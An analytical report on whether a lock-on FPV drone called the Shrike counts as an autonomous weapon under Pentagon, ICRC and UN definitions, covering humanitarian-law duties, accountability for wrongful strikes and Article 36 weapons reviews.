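A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if a pilot does not lock it on to its target. The category includes "fire and forget" munitions that find their target after launch, if the operators' tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target will be in view when the weapon's sensor switches on. Suppose a Shrike pilot decides to attack a lone lorry on a road, but the link fails before lock-on and the software locks on to the lorry by itself. The drone could still be semi-autonomous, depending largely on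 whether the pilot had good reason to expect nothing else in view.

The two definitions are not quite consistent, because one defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and the other defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. A weapon that could select targets, but that nobody means to use that way, seems to fit both. The directive's approval rules settle most such cases by intention. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior approval only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously.

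Ordinary FPV drones probably fall outside the directive because it does not cover manually guided munitions, such as wire-guided ones. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable would presumably be outside it for the same reason. Terminal guidance would bring a drone like the Shrike under the directive, but in the less restricted category.

### The Red Cross's definition

The ICRC, in its March 2026 paper, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger an attack when they detect something that matches a target profile, such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

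A weapon can meet this description without any AI, as a buried mine does. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon leaves them out of its directive and, according to Sari, the UN experts have treated them as a matter for an existing agreement. Very sophisticated tracking software does not necessarily make a drone autonomous in this sense.

According to the ICRC, automating a weapon's navigation or its "locking on" to pre-defined targets does not by itself make the weapon autonomous. A drone that locks on to chosen vehicles could still count as autonomous if it can also search for others.

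"Pre-defined" is a looser term, but it must mean particular targets. It cannot include a type of vehicle described in advance, because that would be a target profile, which is the mark of an autonomous weapon. Whether a particular group can be a pre-defined target is less clear, because the ICRC's definition has no equivalent of the Pentagon's allowance for "specific target groups".

### How the UN wording changed

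The UN text comes from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. The May 2025 version described weapons that "select and engage" a target, on the understanding that selecting a target includes identifying it. Some states objected that identifying and selecting are separate steps, and that the shorter wording might cover weapons the group had never meant to discuss.

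Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the December 2025 draft restored the word "identify". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It also specified that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Without this clause, a government could have argued that its weapon did not identify targets itself, because a person had written the target description.

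The clause left the status of lock-on weapons unclear. A pilot who marks one lorry and a commander who orders attacks on all lorries of a certain type could both be said to set the parameters of a target. When the group met in March 2026, some delegations warned that the draft might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armies already use lawfully.

On 5 March the draft gained an exclusion for attacks in which people choose the specific target. By 5 June, Sari reports, the exclusion applied when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system". It does not apply if they determine only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. For a drone like the Shrike, this exclusion matters more than the argument about "identify".

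The June wording became paragraph 25 of the draft final report, which the chair circulated on 7 July. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it a workable definition and urged states not to narrow it. The chair circulated further suggestions on 11 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session's opening. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate set of suggestions from 31 August that dealt only with paragraph 25.

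One of these would have limited the exclusion to attacks in which people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate objected the next day that the essential question was who determined the target. China's delegate pointed out that some weapons since the First World War have not let operators fix the moment of engagement, and said the condition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Britain suggested "circumstances" in place of the moment and the United States suggested "timing", but Singapore replied that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, only anticipate them.

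A strict reading of the condition could have caused problems for lock-on weapons. A pilot knows roughly when a locked-on drone will reach its target but does not set the exact moment, which changes if the target speeds up or turns.

The delegates also argued over whether the paragraph should describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, or that "can" do so. Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more closely to the functions that characterise the weapon. Britain proposed keeping "can", with support from Norway, Canada and Belgium, among others. That wording covers anything the system is able to do, whereas "to" suggests the system's intended purpose.

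On 3 September the chair left paragraph 25 out of the discussion of his revised draft, telling delegates that his team was still thinking about it, according to another United Nations transcript. On the evening of 4 September he put a text on the screen. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the group understood the words "is capable of" to govern the whole description, so that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

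He explained that in the exclusion, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and the weapon determines which objects in that category to attack, it still falls within the definition. This is very close to the Pentagon's distinction between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank.

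Norway had offered a more detailed reading three days earlier. Its delegate thought the exclusion covered a single vehicle with a known number plate, or a convoy on a particular road, because the convoy's vehicles belong together in space and time. The delegate thought it did not cover enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had named each one. The Pentagon's wording refers to "individual targets" in the plural and does not require them to be in one place. The chair's explanation did not settle whether Norway was right.

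The group adopted the report by consensus that same Friday, the chair told delegates the following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations. The exact wording of the adopted paragraph 25 is unconfirmed, but it is reasonable to rely on the phrases "is capable of" and "specific group of targets", which the chair quoted from the text on the screen. It is unclear whether any condition about timing or circumstances survived, though he mentioned none when he explained the exclusion.

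His explanation carries weight because he gave it as the group's shared understanding, and the transcript shows no delegation challenging it. However, it only explains what he called a working characterisation. Turkey, the only country to respond, said for the record that it considered the paragraph descriptive and open to change.

### Three attacks under the three definitions

The table applies the definitions to three attacks by a drone with terminal guidance. The entries for the UN text rely on the June wording and the chair's September explanation.

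| Attack | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot marks one vehicle and the link drops | semi-autonomous | not autonomous | probably excluded |
| The software drifts to a different vehicle | semi-autonomous if this is a malfunction | depends on how the software picked the vehicle | unclear |
| The drone goes to find any vehicle of a given type | autonomous | autonomous | covered |

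If the pilot marks a single vehicle and the link then drops, the drone is still not an autonomous weapon, even though nobody can call off the strike, because the pilot has already selected the target. The directive does not require an operator to stay in contact with a semi-autonomous weapon, a category that can include fire-and-forget missiles. In the ICRC's terms, the drone is locking on to a pre-defined target. Under the UN text, the case is close to Norway's example of a vehicle with a known number plate.

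This answer assumes that the drone can only follow a marked vehicle. If it also had a mode for finding its own targets, the Pentagon would require the approval needed for autonomous weapons, even if the pilot marked the target on every flight. The ICRC also counts existing weapons with an autonomous mode as autonomous weapons.

The UN text is harder to apply to such a drone. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the drone would always be covered. But the exclusion depends on what people determine for a particular attack, so the same drone might be covered when it goes out to search and excluded when a pilot marks a lorry. The chair said that the two sentences should be read together, but that does not resolve the conflict. A buyer therefore cannot classify the Shrike only from how pilots normally use it.

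If the drone loses the marked lorry behind some trees and hits a different one, it would be natural to conclude that the software chose the second lorry and that the drone was an autonomous weapon, at least for the last few seconds.

The directive does not support that conclusion if the switch was a malfunction. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its users *intend* to attack only selected targets, so a drone that malfunctions is still semi-autonomous. The department has separate terms for such events. A "failure" can result from a malfunction, jamming or a decoy, among other causes, and an "unintended engagement" is the use of force against something that the operators did not mean to attack.

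The answer changes if the manufacturer designs the software to look for a similar vehicle whenever it loses the original one, because the drone is then no longer intended to attack only what the operator selected. A strike after a designed switch could look identical to one after an unintended switch, and an observer would need the software's design or test records to tell which had happened.

Under the ICRC's definition, the result depends more on how the software works. A simple tracker that follows a patch of contrast may slip from one lorry to the next by mistake, but it has no description of a lorry to match, so no target profile triggers the strike. More advanced software may recognise the second lorry as the same type of object and attack it on that basis, which is much closer to selecting a target by profile. The more advanced software is less likely to lose its original target, but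 it may be more likely to count as autonomous when it does.

The UN text gives the least certain answer. Sari argues that selecting a target means choosing between alternatives, and a tracker that slips onto another target by accident has not chosen anything. It would also be odd to treat a tendency to make mistakes as a capability. But if the software can pick up a new target on its own, a manufacturer cannot avoid the definition by calling this a recovery function, because the chair ruled out arguments based on purpose. The exclusion may not help either, since the pilot determined the first lorry as the target and the drone attacked the second.

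None of the three definitions sets an acceptable rate of wrong targets, so a drone that often drifts to the wrong target can be semi-autonomous and still be a bad weapon. Buyers therefore can't take "semi-autonomous" as an assurance that the Shrike will hit what its pilot marked.

A drone sent to find and attack any vehicle of a given type is an autonomous weapon under the definitions of the Pentagon, the ICRC and the UN chair. A person chooses the type, and perhaps the area and time, but the drone chooses which vehicle to hit. The Pentagon does not count a type of vehicle as a specific target group, the ICRC counts it as a target profile, and the UN chair treats it as a category within which the system chooses. The Pentagon would still classify the drone as autonomous if a person watched over the link and could cancel the attack.

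The drone is harder to classify when the target is a convoy. If a commander picks out a particular column of lorries and the drone decides which lorry to hit, the Pentagon would call the drone semi-autonomous, and the UN text would exclude it on Norway's reading. Under the ICRC's definition it might be autonomous, because the commander does not know which lorry it will strike and the software may find one using a general description of a lorry. The disagreement has some practical importance for FPV drones, since vehicles near the front are often close to other vehicles.

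### Whether a software update could change the answer

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can seem too thin to be useful. If the software that follows a marked vehicle can also recognise types of vehicle, it already has most of the functions required to search for a target. An update might then make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see from the outside, and under this contract it could do so on as many as 50,000 drones.

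A change of settings can have the same effect. Sari's example is a homing missile that an operator normally fires at one expected target. If the operator instead lets it attack any target of a given class within a search area, the missile selects the target itself.

Defenders of the definitions can reply that they depend on who selects the target and how people intend to use the weapon, and were never meant to classify hardware. Both can change while the drone looks the same. Sari similarly argues that in the UN debate, the division of work between operator and system matters more than the exact list of functions. In a particular attack, it is usually clear whether a pilot marked the target.

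The Pentagon's directive already covers such changes. If somebody modifies a non-autonomous weapon so that it can select its own targets, the department treats it as an autonomous weapon that needs its own approval, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Commanders may not modify or use a semi-autonomous weapon in that way without permission. The update would move the drone into another category.

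This is a good answer to the claim that the categories are meaningless, but a weaker one to the worry about enforcement. Intentions are hard for outsiders to check, and a government that wants to avoid the autonomous label can declare only its more modest ones. A manufacturer's description may not help much either, as Auterion's inconsistent accounts of its 2025 kits showed.

The reply also fits the UN text less well than the directive, because the UN text depends on capability and the chair expressly set purpose aside. The sensible test of capability is what the drone can do with its current software, since almost any drone with a camera and a computer would qualify if future updates counted. But if a search function is already installed and switched off, the drone may already be "capable of" selecting targets under the UN text, even though it could remain semi-autonomous under the directive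 as long as nobody intended to use that function.

A test of autonomy based on intention lets a manufacturer ship the same software to every customer with some functions disabled, which is cheaper and simpler. A test based on capability is harder to evade, but it may cover drones that no pilot ever uses autonomously. Public descriptions of the Shrike do not establish whether it has any such disabled functions. A buyer who wants a classification that holds under both tests needs a written list of everything the installed software can do, including disabled functions, and a new list with every update.

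## What the laws of war require of its users

A Shrike that only follows a vehicle its pilot has marked is probably not an autonomous weapon, but the pilot's legal duties are much the same either way. International humanitarian law limits how armies fight and protects people who are not fighting. The ICRC stresses that the humans using a weapon must comply with this law, however sophisticated the weapon is.

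Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds Ukraine and Russia. The ICRC publishes it as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The rules that matter most to a drone pilot concern distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means soldiers may attack only enemy fighters, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank meets this test almost anywhere, but a delivery van meets it only in particular circumstances, such as while it is carrying troops. A pilot who doubts whether a person is a civilian must assume they are.

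Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that attackers must use the best means reasonably available to find out what they are attacking, and must get more information if they are in doubt. The pilot does not have to be certain, but Quéguiner considers an attack on mere suspicion a violation of the principle of distinction. The pilot therefore needs a better reason to lock on to a van near the front than that it looks suspicious.

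Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule permits some civilian harm but gives no formula for how much. It applies to what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual outcome doesn't settle whether the attack was proportionate. An FPV pilot has to consider who will be near the target when the drone arrives, as well as who is there at lock-on.

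Article 57 of Protocol I requires attackers to take precautions that reduce the danger to civilians. They must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Most of these duties require only what is feasible, which the ICRC explains as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Quéguiner gives an example from the 1991 Gulf war, when commanders advised pilots to attack city bridges lengthwise so that bombs that missed would fall in the river. For a drone pilot, a similar precaution might be to wait until a targeted van has passed a row of houses before striking it.

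FPV pilots often have little time to take precautions. Quéguiner accepts that when a target appears suddenly, attackers may assess it more quickly, using criteria they have set in advance, but they must still take some real precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch findings that US forces in Iraq in 2003 generally estimated civilian harm well for planned targets but often badly for sudden ones. A drone unit's standing instructions on when to lock on may therefore protect civilians more than any assessment the pilot can make during the flight.

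### A van, a lost link and a change of circumstances

Suppose a pilot watches six armed soldiers climb into a civilian van and drive along an empty road towards the front. The soldiers are lawful targets, and the van is a military objective while it carries them. The pilot locks on from 1 km away, and then the radio link fails. At the speed assumed earlier, the drone will hit the van 36 seconds later.

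The van slows down beside a group of villagers before the drone strikes. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who has lost the video cannot see the villagers, so nothing new becomes apparent. If the video still works but the commands don't get through, the pilot can see them but cannot stop the attack. The ICRC describes the duty as doing everything feasible to stop the attack, so a pilot whose commands cannot reach the drone has probably not breached it.

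The presence of villagers does not automatically make the strike disproportionate either. One cyclist passing a van carrying six soldiers might not be enough, but a crowded bus stop very probably would be. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about many cases in between.

Legally, it matters more whether the pilot should have locked on. Armies buy terminal guidance because links fail, so a pilot can hardly call a lost link unforeseeable. If the van was already approaching a village, the pilot should have expected it to be among civilians by the time the drone arrived. The strike may have been an accident that broke no rule if the road was empty at lock-on and the villagers then came out of a wood.

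Lawyers have considered a similar case, a NATO attack in Serbia in April 1999. An American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The aircraft then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the attack for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, concluded that the person controlling the first bomb had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and that there were insufficient grounds to investigate.

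The committee was divided over whether the second bomb involved recklessness, but agreed not to recommend an investigation of that attack either. It was deciding whether to begin a criminal inquiry, so its conclusion is not a finding that everyone took enough care. The difference between the two bombs is still useful for the van example. If the first drone fails to stop the van and the pilot has seen the villagers, a second drone is a new attack, and the pilot has to decide again whether it is lawful.

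The duty to stop an attack continues after launch for as long as the pilot has a radio link to the drone. Quéguiner describes another NATO pilot in 1999 who noticed a church near the radar station he was attacking and steered the weapon into the woods, where it exploded harmlessly. A Shrike pilot with a working link would have to do the same if the drone's design allowed it. A design that ended the pilot's control at lock-on, even though the radio still worked, would be hard to defend.

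Suppose instead that the soldiers hear the drone, stop the van and get out with their hands up. Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. Soldiers who run from the van have not surrendered. The prohibition covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering. The pilot needs video to recognise a surrender and a command link to respond to it. If the link still works, the pilot must call off the strike.

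Soldiers can surrender to drones in this war. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) discusses Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project, which invites Russian soldiers to do so. A soldier who raises his hands to an approaching Shrike may believe that somebody is watching even if the link has failed and nobody is. He has no obvious way to tell such a drone from one whose pilot can still spare him.

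### Whether a strike nobody can stop needs stricter limits

The ICRC argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and time it is active. It considers this possible only with strict limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration. As with such a weapon, nobody can revise the decision to attack once a drone has lost its link after lock-on. The same limits could therefore apply on a smaller scale. Pilots would lock on only shortly before impact, only where the target could not reach civilians first, and only to targets very likely to remain military.

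Defenders of terminal guidance can reply that gunners cannot recall a shell either. A howitzer shell fired at long range can fly for a minute or more, and nobody thinks artillery is unlawful for that reason. Weapons that steer themselves to a chosen target are also not new. The US Navy used a radar-guided glide bomb of this kind against ships in 1945, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021).

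The comparison with artillery is sound in that neither a shell nor a locked-on drone can be recalled, but a shell lands near where the gunner aimed. If a targeted van drives away, the shell hits the road where it was, and the gunner could at least assess who lived or worked there. A locked-on drone follows the van, so the pilot knows what it should hit but not exactly where. This is a good reason to set stricter limits on time and place for a drone following a moving target than for a shell fired at a fixed point.

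Whether better aim spares bystanders depends on what the army would otherwise use. A shell is usually less accurate than a guided FPV drone and explodes with much more force, so a drone is probably safer for people in nearby houses. A Shrike does not have this advantage over a drone on a fibre-optic cable, which the pilot controls until impact. An FPV drone without guidance may crash almost anywhere with a live charge if its link fails, but it is also less likely to reach its target, which could save a civilian standing nearby.

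The duty of precaution covers the choice between these weapons. The ICRC thinks the rules may require an attacker to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene over an autonomous one, if using it is feasible and the ability to intervene would reduce civilian harm. This duty, in Article 57, applies to all means of attack, so the reasoning should extend to a lock-on drone.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule requires a state to use the most precise weapon available. Quéguiner reports that most of the legal literature recognises no such duty, but he argues that a state must use the precise weapons it has when they would reduce civilian harm and using them is practical. He does not think it has a duty to buy them. If he is right, delivery of 50,000 Shrikes would affect what Ukrainian units may lawfully do with their other weapons. Near houses, a unit might have to use a Shrike instead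 of artillery, and a cable drone instead of a Shrike if it had one that could do the job.

### Why people and borrowed vehicles are the hardest cases

Limits on the type of target are harder to justify for a lock-on drone than limits on time and place, because a person has already looked at the target. The ICRC's reasons for treating some targets as especially difficult come from its analysis of autonomous weapons.

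People are the hardest case because their legal protection depends on what they are doing and why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for himself, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is helping the enemy. A sensor may have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender from one about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because countries including the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as a surrender.

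Objects that are only temporarily military raise a similar problem. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, so anything matching their description is usually a lawful target. But a utility truck may carry soldiers one day and a family the next. The ICRC warns that a weapon built to attack trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Much of this reasoning does not apply when a pilot has chosen the target. The pilot in the van example saw armed soldiers get in, which is context that a general description of a van leaves out. But circumstances can still change before impact, and a person can surrender or collapse in a second or two, much faster than soldiers can leave a van. The case for keeping a working link is therefore stronger when the target is a person on foot than when it is a vehicle.

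The ICRC's reasoning applies in full if the software moves to another target. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding what the target is in law, and establishing which particular person or object it is. He argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon will strike. A pilot can complete all four tasks before lock-on, but only for the van in the picture. If the drone moves to a second van, nobody has checked whether soldiers or civilians are inside.

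The weapon's users therefore need to understand how its tracking fails. The ICRC, which is mainly concerned with autonomous weapons, makes the same point about ordinary guided bombs. An attacker who does not know whether a bomb relies on GPS or a laser cannot judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy is using false signals or smoke. Likewise, a Shrike pilot cannot sensibly estimate the danger to nearby civilians without knowing how often the software loses its target in traffic or among trees.

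### Who answers for a wrongful strike

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, within a responsible chain of command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that this responsibility means little without meaningful human control. A lock-on drone meets these requirements more easily than a weapon that searches for targets by itself, because a particular pilot chose the target.

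The pilot is responsible for that choice. Under Protocol I, deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, as is launching an indiscriminate attack knowing it will cause excessive civilian harm. A pilot who knowingly locks on to a family's van cannot use the software as an excuse. An order is not a complete excuse either. Quéguiner gives the example of a tank driver who is ordered to destroy a bridge and sees civilians sheltering under it. The driver must at least suspend the attack until the civilians can leave or his superiors confirm the order.

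An honest mistake is much less likely to lead to a conviction. In April 1999 NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo that the crews took for a military convoy. About 70 to 75 people died, many of them refugees travelling with tractors and carts. The ICTY committee thought a closer look from a lower altitude could have helped the crews, but it did not find them or their commanders reckless enough to face criminal charges. A drone pilot who misidentified one van after a reasonable effort would probably have a stronger defence.

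Commanders are responsible for their own orders, and for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes if they knew of them or had information that should have warned them. Software is not a subordinate, so if the drone drifts to the wrong van and the pilot has committed no crime, there may have been no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that the time between authorising an autonomous weapon and its attack lets a commander deny knowing what it would do. With a lock-on drone that period is short, so the excuse is weaker, and it is weaker still if the commander had already received reports that the software often lost its target near civilian traffic.

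The state is usually the easiest party to hold responsible in principle. Protocol I makes it responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A claim against the state requires a violation, but not the conviction of a particular pilot. If the pilot, the commander and the army all took the precautions they should have, the state can argue that the death of a civilian in the second van was a lawful accident. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* mentions one proposed remedy, "war torts", which would make states answer for harm from autonomous weapons when no individual is to blame.

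Protocol I has no separate rules on the liability of weapons manufacturers. A claim against Auterion or SkyFall would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on defective products, and a victim would not be a party to the companies' contract. An employee who knowingly helped somebody commit a war crime could face prosecution, but selling a weapon that later fails is very different. *Warfare* (2026) suggests that it may be better to blame the person who decided to use an autonomous weapon than the weapon. That is reasonable if the person understood the weapon's limits. A supplier that concealed a known tracking fault should bear much of the blame, and the army would at least want a right to recover from it what the army had paid to victims.

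Proving any of this would be difficult. The strike destroys the drone, and the last image the pilot received may show a lawful target but not what happened afterwards. It may be unclear whether the pilot chose the wrong van or the software switched to it after lock-on. The wreckage and witnesses may also be in territory the enemy controls.

Other cameras can sometimes help. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* describes a strike in the Ukrainian city of Sumy in which a surveillance camera recorded a drone pursuing and hitting a person on the street. The front has few such cameras, and video can be disputed. After the Grdelica attack, a German researcher questioned whether the footage NATO had released was playing at real speed, which affected how much time the person controlling the bomb appeared to have to react.

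States can also withhold the evidence. Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission can investigate only if the countries involved have accepted its authority or agree to a particular inquiry. It publishes its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that ten drones searched for and attacked people without human input in about mid-2024. The report became public only about two years later.

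A buyer could require the ground equipment to save the video, the object marked at lock-on, the time the link failed and the software version. These records would show which target the pilot chose and whether it looked lawful, but not what the drone did after the link failed. Investigators could compare them with evidence from the impact site. The records would be of little use to victims, however, unless the army had to give them to an investigator outside the unit that carried out the strike.

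## How such a weapon is reviewed and tested before use

Article 36 of Protocol I also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine, before anyone uses it, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state may not field a weapon that would be prohibited in all circumstances, but it can field one that would be prohibited only in some, with conditions. A review of the Shrike would probably result in conditions, such as limits on where pilots may lock on.

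### The legal review under Article 36

The duty to review the weapon falls on the state, so Auterion and SkyFall cannot fulfil it for Ukraine. The treaty does not specify who in the government should conduct the review. Articles of War's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) places the review at national level, for example in a defence ministry. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, would accept a committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, but doubts that people in the field would know enough to review a complex AI weapon.

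The reviewers are lawyers who depend on tests run by others, often the manufacturer. Buchan warns that good test results may be partly luck if nobody can explain why the software succeeds. Software trained on limited data may also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and an enemy could alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. These problems are worse for software that has learned to recognise objects than for a simple contrast tracker, which engineers can explain more easily.

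Buchan suggests strict conditions for a weapon whose engineers cannot satisfy the reviewers, such as using it only in stable surroundings or keeping it under direct human control throughout. Constant human control would defeat the purpose of terminal guidance, so a reviewer of the Shrike would more likely restrict where it is used and what it attacks.

The review should begin early, since Article 36 covers study and development as well as purchase. The review concerns the weapon's normal or expected use, and reviewers do not have to foresee every misuse. For the Shrike, expected use includes continuing to fly after the radio link fails.

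Guidance that completes a strike without the pilot changes the Shrike's performance enough to justify a new review, even though SkyFall was making the drone before this contract. Buchan cites the Dutch and Swiss position that a review of a missile must take account of its targeting sensor, and treats software the same way if an attack depends on it.

Governments usually keep these reviews secret on national security grounds, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a careful review from a careless one, or from none at all. More than 170 states are parties to Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. An outsider therefore can't tell from Ukraine's silence whether it reviewed the Shrike.

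### What the Pentagon requires

The United States is not a party to Protocol I and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 separately requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons. This describes the 2023 text, and it is unclear whether the revision ordered in 2026 has replaced it.

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

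Before development, the Department of Defense requires these officials to verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force
- the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for further input
- the design and the plans for using it account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets
- there are plans for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures
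- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before the weapon is fielded, officials need evidence that tests have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions and that its developers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need adequate training and controls they can understand. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review.

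The directive gives no reason for exempting semi-autonomous weapons from this approval. The likely reason is that the operator already exercises much of the human judgment the officials would look for by choosing the target. Armies also have many kinds of homing weapon, and reviewing them all would take the same few officials a great deal of time.

Under the exemption, a drone that often drifts to the wrong lorry could avoid senior approval, even though a more accurate drone that searches for lorries would need it.

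Even with the exemption, semi-autonomous weapons need a legal review and rigorous tests of their hardware and software in realistic conditions. The department also wants a written record of why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, made before development and again before fielding. A buyer of the Shrike could reasonably ask for a similar document.

When the military need is urgent, any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the approval. The waiver covers the senior review and its requirements. On a plain reading, the directive's general rules on testing and legal review still apply, because they are in other sections.

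The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It sets no maximum failure rate and leaves the department to decide what is acceptable.

### Which checks apply in Ukraine

Article 36 binds Ukraine. In a 2024 report, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that its Legal Department was reviewing weapons case by case while it designed a permanent system. The ministry planned a commission of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist. It expected to adopt the necessary legal act by the end of that year, but it is unclear whether it did.

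The commission would first check a weapon against specific treaties, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, and then against the general principles of the laws of war. No treaty specifically bans terminal guidance, so the second check would matter more for the Shrike's software. That check would be hard to complete without a software expert, and the commission's planned membership does not guarantee one.

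The same report said that attack drones let their users change or abandon a mission in real time. A reviewer could not rely on this ability for a drone whose link has failed.

Ukraine's purchasing rules favor speed. Drone makers apply for codification, which registers a product for military supply and takes 10 days once the paperwork is complete, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. The ministry's answers to manufacturers in that document do not mention a legal review, although the Legal Department may conduct one separately. *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, an undated ministry announcement, adds that the military can buy unmanned systems on the strength of the manufacturer's own quality certificate. The state requires no further oversight, and the manufacturer is fully responsible for quality.

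These rules are reasonable in a war where jamming changes within months, but a quality certificate is a poor substitute for an independent test of guidance software. A manufacturer can certify that every drone meets its specification even if the specification includes nothing about hitting the wrong target.

Combat experience provides another check. Under a ministry order described by the anti-corruption agency NACP, Ukraine will base its drone requirements on battlefield data and on how well particular products have worked in combat. The law firm Asters describes a separate government procedure for buying innovative products, using them experimentally in combat and codifying them afterwards. Combat trials should quickly show whether a drone works under real jamming, but any civilians nearby share the risk, so the legal review should come first.

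| Check | Does it bind Ukraine? | Position of the Shrike |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 legal review | yes | unclear whether Ukraine has carried one out |
| Pentagon senior approval | no | a drone that only follows chosen targets would be exempt anyway |
| Pentagon testing and legal review | no | could matter if the Pentagon is the buyer |
| Ukrainian codification | yes, under Ukraine's own supply rules | unclear whether it covers the version with Auterion's guidance |
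| Manufacturer's quality certificate | yes, under Ukraine's own purchasing rules | unclear what it covers |

The rules that apply also depend on who buys the drones. Directive 3000.09 applies to Defense Department bodies and covers acquisition as well as use, so a Pentagon purchase for Ukraine might trigger its testing rules. Auterion's having its headquarters in the United States would not be enough to trigger them. If a European government is paying, it may have its own duty to review the weapon under Article 36, which covers "acquisition", though it is debatable whether that includes buying weapons only to give them away.

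The Stockholm research institute SIPRI says that reviewing weapons with autonomous features takes complex tests and a lot of money and expertise, which gives states a strong reason to cooperate. The Pentagon may have results from testing Auterion's 2025 kits that would help Ukraine, but those results could not replace trials on the Shrike, because developers tune the guidance to each type of drone.

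### Why an update can undo an approval

Reviewers approve a weapon based on how it behaved in testing, but a software update can change that behaviour. For example, an update that helps the drone find its target again after the target passes behind trees might also make the drone more likely to lock onto a different vehicle. The earlier tests would then no longer show how often the drone strikes the wrong vehicle.

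The ICRC holds that a state must review an autonomous weapon again if a software change affects how it selects or attacks targets. A lock-on drone would also need a new review after such a change, because states must review any weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects. US Army rules quoted by Articles of War also say that a legal review is no longer valid if the fielded weapon differs from the one described in the request for review.

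Lawyers disagree about how often autonomous weapons should be reviewed. Australia's official guide extends the review across their whole working life. Buchan thinks only a material change requires a new review, so a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not need one. Buchan's test is more practical for software that changes every few weeks, but somebody has to decide which updates are material. The supplier should not make that decision alone, because a new review could delay its deliveries.

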